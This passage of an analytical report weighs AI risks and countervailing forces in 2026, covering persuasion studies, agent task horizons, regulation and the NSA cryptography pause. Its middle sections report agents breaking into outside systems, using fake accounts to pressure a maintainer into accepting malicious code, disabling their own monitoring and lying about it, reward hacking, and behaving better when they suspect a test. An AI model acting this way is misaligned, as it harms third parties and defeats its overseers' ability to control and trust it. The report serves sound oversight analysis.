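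The midterm result is good evidence against an overwhelming effect, but it is almost no help in detecting a small one. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. A four-point polling error would also hide an effect of 0.2. And viewers can ignore an AI-generated advertisement like any other. The influence operations are better evidence for the demand-side argument, because they could generate text cheaply and still failed to find readers.

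### Which kinds of influence people resist

Velez and colleagues showed that people resist covert political arguments from a chatbot they use for other purposes. The arguments had a small effect, although the study tested only one economic policy for eight weeks.

Few people reply to unsolicited campaign messages, but nobody has measured how the conversations affect votes, so the evidence of resistance is partial. The claim that demand for false content is already met rests on argument. An influence operation may fail because its audience already has enough propaganda or because its posts are dull.

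Nothing in the experiments suggests that people will much resist persuasion when they ask an AI for advice on an open question or agree to a long conversation with one. People also can't protect themselves from forged pictures by inspecting them.

Limited attention should last as a defence, since people won't have more time to read when text becomes cheaper to produce. More capable AI could get around it by becoming the place where people look for news, products and advice. A company that built a bias into a popular assistant would not have to win anyone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, which decide what positions their models will argue for.

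### A trial among real voters

The missing study is a randomised trial of AI persuasion in a real election, among people who did not sign up for an experiment, with votes as the outcome. Low reply rates make the obvious design impractical. To detect a difference of *d* in the share voting for a candidate who has about half the vote, with the usual 80% chance of success, each group needs roughly

*n* = 3.92 ÷ *d*²

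people. Suppose 1.7% of voters reply and the conversation wins over 4 in 100 of them. The average effect on everyone who gets a text is then about 0.07 percentage points, and detecting it would take more than 8 million people per group.

Researchers could instead text everyone and randomise only those who reply. Half would talk to an AI that argues for a candidate, and half to one that only explains how to vote. The study would need about 2,450 people per group, or roughly 290,000 texts, plus extra to make up for people who don't answer the survey after the election. Multiplying the result by the reply rate would give the campaign's average effect across everyone texted. If the conversations changed many votes, only low reply rates would be protecting voters, and reply rates could rise as people get used to talking to AI.

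Such a trial would not cover assistants that people consult every day. To study those, researchers would have to repeat Velez and colleagues' experiment for a year or more and include questions on which most people have no settled view, such as a local ballot measure.

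## Autonomous agents against unreliability, better training and human oversight

Autonomous agents can do harm that nobody asked for, whereas a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a propaganda campaign usually starts with a person who means harm. For example, an agent given a task, access to a computer and several hours without supervision may take a step that its user would have forbidden. As agents manage longer tasks, people leave them unsupervised for longer and check fewer of their steps.

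Several things may keep the damage down. Agents still fail often, so people don't trust them with much. Developers train newer models to misbehave less. People also restrict what agents can touch, watch what they do and stop them when something goes wrong. A simple formula shows where each of these acts:

incidents = *n* × *m* × (1 − *s*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks people give to agents, *m* is the share of tasks in which an agent starts doing something harmful that nobody wanted, and *s* is the share of those cases that oversight stops in time. Unreliability limits *n*, training lowers *m* and oversight raises *s*. If *n* grows fivefold, the number of incidents stays level only if *m* falls from, say, 5% to 1%, or *s* rises from 50% to 90%.

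### How long a task agents can finish

The usual measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

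*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

In this formula, *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the agent works, and agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

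*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR figures showing that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023. By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). At that pace it grows tenfold a year, compared with less than fourfold at the 2019–2025 pace.

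Even people who follow these figures closely expected less. In January, Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 80th percentile of that forecast was 40 hours, about a working week.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work that matters. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the model's horizon was 14.5 hours at 50% success but only 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a *b* of about 0.53, and the same curve gives a 90% horizon of about 14 minutes. A company that wanted a 90% success rate could therefore have trusted the model with tasks of about that length, though the curve is less reliable that far from its midpoint.

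METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 14 times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 3.8 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would take about 14 months to go from succeeding at a given task half the time to succeeding four times in five.

### Why the measurements are getting worse

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, concluded in November that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. To find where an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress.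 Understanding AI reports that METR's staff have warned against taking such results too literally.

Long tasks are also expensive to time, so METR more often has to estimate how long a person would need. With few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and hardly changed those of older models. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR also estimated how long those would take a person.

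The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain away the recent growth, which took place above 30 minutes. It is well established that time horizons are growing, but the exact estimates in hours deserve little weight.

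### What unreliability protects against

People hold back some work from agents. In Epoch AI's survey, even people who design software with AI seldom left nearly all of the work to it. METR's tasks also make agents look somewhat more capable than they are, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score them. Agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

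The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for METR, whose staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents may therefore stay unreliable for longer at choosing a research direction or running a business than at writing code.

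Unreliability is a good defence against harm that takes many correct steps in a row. If a plan has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about once in 90 attempts. One such plan is what METR calls a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without their developer's knowledge. METR studied the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Unreliability may therefore no longer be a barrier to small rogue deployments.

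Unreliability is a poor defence when an agent can fail without consequence and try again. An agent with a 5% chance of doing some kind of damage in each run has a 99% chance of doing it at least once in 100 runs. Unreliable agents also cause accidents. An agent that misunderstands its task can delete the wrong files, which takes no skill.

The evidence only partly supports unreliability as an opposing force. Researchers have measured how often agents fail, but not how much harm those failures prevent. Unreliability also becomes a weaker opposing force as autonomous agents improve, because a longer time horizon means that they fail less often at any given task.

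### Agents out of bounds in 2026

The most closely studied incident of 2026 began in July, when AISI gave several models a cybersecurity test that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that an agent took action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

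AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But according to The Hacker News's *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Mythos 5 had spent 34 hours on its attack, so nearly all of it must have happened before anyone noticed. The malicious code never entered the project, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

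Anthropic took longer to discover four incidents of its own. In each, Claude was doing a security test built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 records, but missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August.

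These incidents did some damage. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that in one incident, Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and compromised a security company. Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records, so its monitoring had not caught them as they happened.

The July attack on Hugging Face also began in a test. OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI's barriers had failed by then, which left Hugging Face to defend itself with an open-weight model.

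In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data. The government didn't learn of it until September, so for about three months the people responsible for the data could not check what the agent had reached or warn anyone. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

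By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). A few days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents may only have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

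The known harm from all these cases is small, but the delays are more worrying. AISI took about an hour to stop its agents once it knew about them, but discovery or disclosure took between a day and seven months, so an agent that did serious damage in an afternoon would have finished before anyone noticed.

Most of the incidents with a known setting also took place during security tests, in which people instruct models to attack computers. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an office assistant would go wrong, but a better one to what happens when a barrier fails. In several cases, the agent continued past the failed barrier without stopping.

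### Cheating rates

The latest evidence on training comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December by the security startup Gray Swan. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent appears to complete a task by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, as Faisal explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

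| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between Astra and Sol, but not the one between Astra and Grok. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so more capable models don't necessarily misbehave more. The open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, which suggests that skill spreads to other developers faster than good behaviour does.

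Gray Swan compares finished products, which differ in size and much else besides training, so its results don't show how much of the improvement training caused. If the best rate, 0.8%, held in everyday work, a company that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day would still see 80 cases of cheating daily. Most would be trivial, like a skipped test or a faked result.

Small cheats may still matter, because developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and a successful cheat earns the same reward as honest work. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to worse kinds of misconduct. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in every one of its tests of what models can do.

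### The attack replayed

AISI then examined whether other models would have behaved as Mythos 5 did in July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that long-running agents keep of their own work, as it stood just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let a model continue from there. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions, so nobody could be harmed.

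Once Järviniemi and colleagues had made about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the model could usually give the right answer about the attack but continued with it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have worked better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks. If that is right, a model's answers about what it would do are weak evidence of what it will do six hours into a job.

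Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations that they described as harmful when asked. In many attacks, their written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people. When it did, the models often argued that the target must be simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument for this, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. The researchers observed no bad arguments that the maintainer was real, though one would expect some if the model were just careless.

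The newest Claude model in the experiment, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But it also wrote more often that it might be in a test of its behaviour, and models that wrote this generally didn't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains why newer models did better.

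The two explanations can produce the same numbers. If a model attacks in a share *a* of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never attacks when it does, testers will observe

attack rate = (1 − *w*) × *a*

where *w* is the share of runs in which it suspects a test. Suppose *a* is 60%. A model that suspects a test in 10% of runs will attack in 54% of them. If its successor suspects one in 90% of runs, the rate drops to 6%, although the successor is just as dangerous whenever it thinks the situation is real.

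GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of this part of their analysis. More realistic tests would help, as would reporting the attack rate separately for runs in which the model shows no suspicion, though a model can have suspicions it doesn't write down.

The evidence for better training is partial. Newer models from some developers misbehave less in tests, but nobody has shown that this carries over to real use, and showing it will get harder as models become better at recognising tests.

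### Permissions, monitoring and the off switch

Oversight can work even when the agent behaves badly, because permissions limit what it can reach. An agent that could read files on the shared system but not delete them could not have destroyed the other team's work, however badly it misjudged the task. It also couldn't have freed up any space, so somebody has to decide which tasks are worth the risk.

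One experiment has measured the effect of permissions. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* reports that the security company Cogent told five frontier models to cheat, then applied one fixed rule to the actions their tools would carry out. Successful cheating fell by roughly 79%. Cogent sells security, and agents that cheat on instruction may differ from agents that cheat unprompted. Still, the benefit of permissions has been demonstrated, though only in one test. A fixed rule also doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

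Monitoring covers the actions that an agent's permissions have to allow. Since people can't read everything that agents do, developers usually have one AI model check the actions and written reasoning of another. This makes very large reviews possible. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered about 481 million records, and a first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years to get through those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

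Volume is therefore less of an obstacle than it would be with human reviewers alone, but monitoring also depends on models staying easy to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. As with testing before release, the driver directly affects the force that opposes it.

So far, people have been able to stop agents when they tried. AISI's containment within an hour is the clearest case, and none of the agents in these incidents is known to have resisted being switched off. But someone must first know that an agent needs stopping, and in an hour an agent can do what might take a human intruder most of a day.

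The evidence for monitoring and stopping agents is partial. People have done both in real incidents, but nobody has measured how much damage this prevented. Both would help more if people noticed problems sooner, so the time between an agent's first forbidden action and its discovery is a better measure of oversight than the time needed to shut the agent down.

### What the research says about losing control

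Full loss of control would be much worse than any of these incidents. The main argument that it could happen comes from pessimists, who claim that a capable AI would gather resources and protect itself whatever its goals.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how well experiments support this. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that an AI would need to escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property and applied outside the laboratory. A study that clearly failed any of these tests counted as speculative, whatever its result.

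The overall verdict, published in October, was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The evidence for deception was the broadest, with seven assessments, but some of it may reflect models imitating patterns in artificial situations. Two studies of self-copying gave conflicting evidence. On situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation, the evidence leaned slightly against. No study did well on whether its findings would apply in real use.

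"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. Uuk and colleagues state that their result doesn't refute the theory, since the dangerous behaviour may appear only in models more capable than those anyone has tested. They also point out that the best evidence may be impossible to get responsibly, because proving that an AI can escape and copy itself across the internet would require letting it do so.

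That is a fair concession, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a worrying result supports the theory and a reassuring one can always mean that the models weren't capable enough, experiments can only strengthen belief in it. Supporters could avoid this by saying in advance how capable a model must be before they expect it to protect itself or gather resources. If models passed that point and did neither, the theory would lose support.

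The review is also already dated, because it covers only models released up to mid-2025. Its finding on situational awareness fits poorly with a late 2026 experiment that had to exclude a model because it recognised the simulation too often. The year's incidents, in which barriers failed by accident, supply some of the real-world evidence that the laboratory studies lacked and that would have been irresponsible to produce deliberately.

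Those incidents support a narrower claim than the theory makes. The agents at AISI and Hugging Face deceived people or broke into systems to finish a test that people had set them. This shows that agents will sometimes override other people's interests to complete a task, but not that they seek power for its own sake or would fight to keep it. The review also leaves out a slower way to lose control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer check them. Longer time horizons make that more likely even if every agent behaves well.

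### Counting incidents against use

Incident reports can't show whether agents are getting safer, because nobody publishes how much work agents do in total. The existing figures vary enormously depending on what one counts. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. Anthropic found four cases in 481 million records, or about one in 120 million. In most of those records, the agent had no way to reach anyone else's systems, whereas AISI's test gave it ample opportunity to do so.

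A useful measure would be the number of incidents per million tasks in which an agent could have affected outside systems. Developers would need to agree on what counts as an incident and report security tests separately from ordinary use. For each incident, they would record the model, the damage, and the times at which the agent started, someone noticed, and the agent stopped.

They would also have to keep the search method constant. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases, so a more thorough search can raise the number of incidents found even while agents are improving. One remedy is to draw a random sample of tasks every quarter and have outside reviewers check it the same way each time.

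At first, the small number of incidents would make it hard to detect a change in their rate. Suppose the true rate halves from one year to the next while the amount of agent use studied stays the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, reviewers would need to find about 47 incidents in the first year and 23 in the second. A single developer might not have that many, so companies would have to pool their records or include near misses.

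The rate of incidents per task would then have to fall faster than use grows for the number of incidents to fall. If people give agents five times as many tasks each year, the rate has to drop by 80% a year to keep the number of incidents level. If the rate only halved each year, each task would be less likely to cause an incident, but there would still be two and a half times as many incidents each year.

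## Competition between developers against regulation and public opposition

Developers could make such incidents rarer by testing each model for longer. But a company that does this alone may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, even though its caution benefits everyone. Governments, voters and the companies themselves have tried to change this. Most of their efforts have changed what companies publish or promise, while a few have changed what companies release or research.

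Suppose, as an invented example, that three more months of testing would cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. On average that saves the world $10 billion, and it costs the company $2 billion in lost business. The testing is clearly worthwhile. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is just $1 billion, so it releases the model. A company that cares only about its own money waits when

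*q* × *p* × *D* > *c*

where *D* is the damage, *p* is how much waiting reduces its probability, *q* is the share of the damage the company would pay for, and *c* is what waiting costs it. Liability laws raise *q*. A rule that applies to every developer lowers *c*, because customers can't leave for a rival that has to wait too. If *c* fell to $0.5 billion in the example, the testing would pay for itself and the company would have little reason to fight the rule.

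Real companies are more complicated than the example. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This fits the example but doesn't prove that competition was the reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

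### Laws that produce reports

Three laws place direct duties on the developers of frontier models:

| Law | Start | What the largest developers must do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
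| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. It did not propose changing the starting dates of the rules for general-purpose models, but models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

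For a company with Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $81 billion, the largest European fine would be about $2.4 billion. The largest fine under SB 53 would be $1 million, which equals about six and a half minutes of that revenue.

So far, the effects of regulation have been on disclosure. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the European regulator, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. But it apparently did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. LawAI describes no penalties, and the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months.

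Part of the problem is the act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. If "property" means physical objects, as it seems to, a break-in that damages only software may not count. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. It is also unclear whether the act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

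SB 53 has a similar gap. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face attack might not have required a report. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of the incidents developers must report.

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Algorithms are improving about threefold a year, so in about two years developers could match a model at the threshold with a tenth of the compute, and the new model would fall outside the law. LawAI therefore wants the duty to apply to the developer, whatever the size of the model.

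### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results.

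The accord is not legally binding. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord allows for later laws but contains no commitment to pass any.

Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an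 auditor has found anything.

Open-weight models are another weakness of the September accord, which is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models. All of its signatories except Anthropic have published open-weight models, but Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, the Chinese developers of several leading ones, did not sign. A signatory's monitoring would also not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The Next Web wrote in August that a separate, earlier arrangement, the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, reportedly did not cover open-source ones.

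### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government has also intervened directly, with faster results. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for trusted security partners. Three days later the government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 became available again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

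The government acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the suspension took almost no capability away from attackers.

In response, Anthropic changed the product by adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system trained to detect dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

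Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and to set aside computing power for official testing. It asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The formula would predict this request, because Anthropic had just put itself at a disadvantage by waiting while its rivals kept selling.

OpenAI soon faced milder government pressure. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to delay the wider release. The public got the flagship version 13 days later. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

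Both interventions delayed a release, but there is no sign that either delayed work on the next model. They also did nothing about the Hugging Face incident, which arose in the same weeks. According to LawAI, the incident was already under way when GPT-5.6 went on sale, and its main cause was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The US government may be doing more about unreleased AI models than the public knows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models and sometimes delays them. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers it smart and proactive. The policy is hard to judge because outsiders don't know which models the government stopped or whether the delays made them safer. In September,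 ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models.

### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's latest request went beyond releases to research. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the encryption internet users rely on is weaker than people thought. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

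Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic reportedly paused its work in October and Google in November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first.

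The companies' joint statement said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now.

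If Reuters' sources are right, companies stopped searching for weaknesses in encryption and hurried to replace the encryption that has them. That would be the best example so far of a response that redirected development, but it may not be a model for other dangers. Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about cryptography, but called it a special case because the government has a strong interest in it.

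The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. One source told Reuters that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If a leader with a lead of *L* months pauses for *P* months, and its rival meanwhile advances at a fraction *r* of its normal pace, the remaining lead is

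*L* − *r* × *P*

If a rival keeps working at full speed during a pause (*r* = 1), a two-month pause cuts a three-month lead to one month. But a rival that partly relies on copying the leader's work will slow down when the leader stops. If its speed halves (*r* = 0.5), two months of the lead remain. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' findings, and the more China depends on such theft, the less it gains from a pause. Nobody outside the agencies can estimate *r* well, and the 90-day figure for the lead describes AI models in general, not cryptography.

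### Promises that companies make to themselves

Many developers have also said in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The rest of the model was still due for general release, so OpenAI gave up little of its ordinary business.

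Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet it. On 10 November the company said it had met this threshold. Its amended S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, says the company based this decision on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days before the announcement, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been.

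Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before it disclosed this. Two weeks later, it still said only that it might slow down or hold back. The threshold has given investors new information, but there is no public evidence yet that it has changed how fast Anthropic builds.

Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think they can fix these problems, while others want training to stop.

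Staff are also debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. That would keep criminals from using the models, but a company could still use them to build their successors, and the public would know less about the company's models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. These worries come from people with unusually good access to the evidence, but they have not yet led to any restraint.

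A developer can lose business by keeping a promise. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the department declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered its products removed from defence systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using Claude in the department's work. According to LawAI, a federal appeals court upheld the decision even though it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

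But Anthropic survived the loss. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, so a developer can apparently refuse some uses of its product and still grow. Falling behind on capability would probably hurt it much more, because every customer would then have a reason to leave.

### Votes against data centres

The public has less influence over AI models than over the data centres they require. By CNBC's count, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that they sided against the industry almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

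It is too early to tell whether the votes reduced total construction or only moved it elsewhere. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a large project that voters blocked in November might not have been ready until late 2028.

The effect of local opposition depends heavily on whether blocked projects can relocate. Suppose voters block 20 of 100 equally large projects, and 15 of those find another town after a six-month delay. Total construction then falls by 5%. If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry makes up that loss in about three weeks. If none of the 20 projects found another site, making up the loss would take about three months.

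Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as opponents' reasons. A developer could remove many of these objections by paying for its own clean power and using less water, and still train the same model. If opposition makes sites scarcer, competition might even increase, since each company would have more reason to secure land before its rivals.

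Worry about AI itself is also widespread. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. But majority opinion doesn't automatically become law. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in 2026 after political groups on both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily on the race.

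### Who gains from stricter rules

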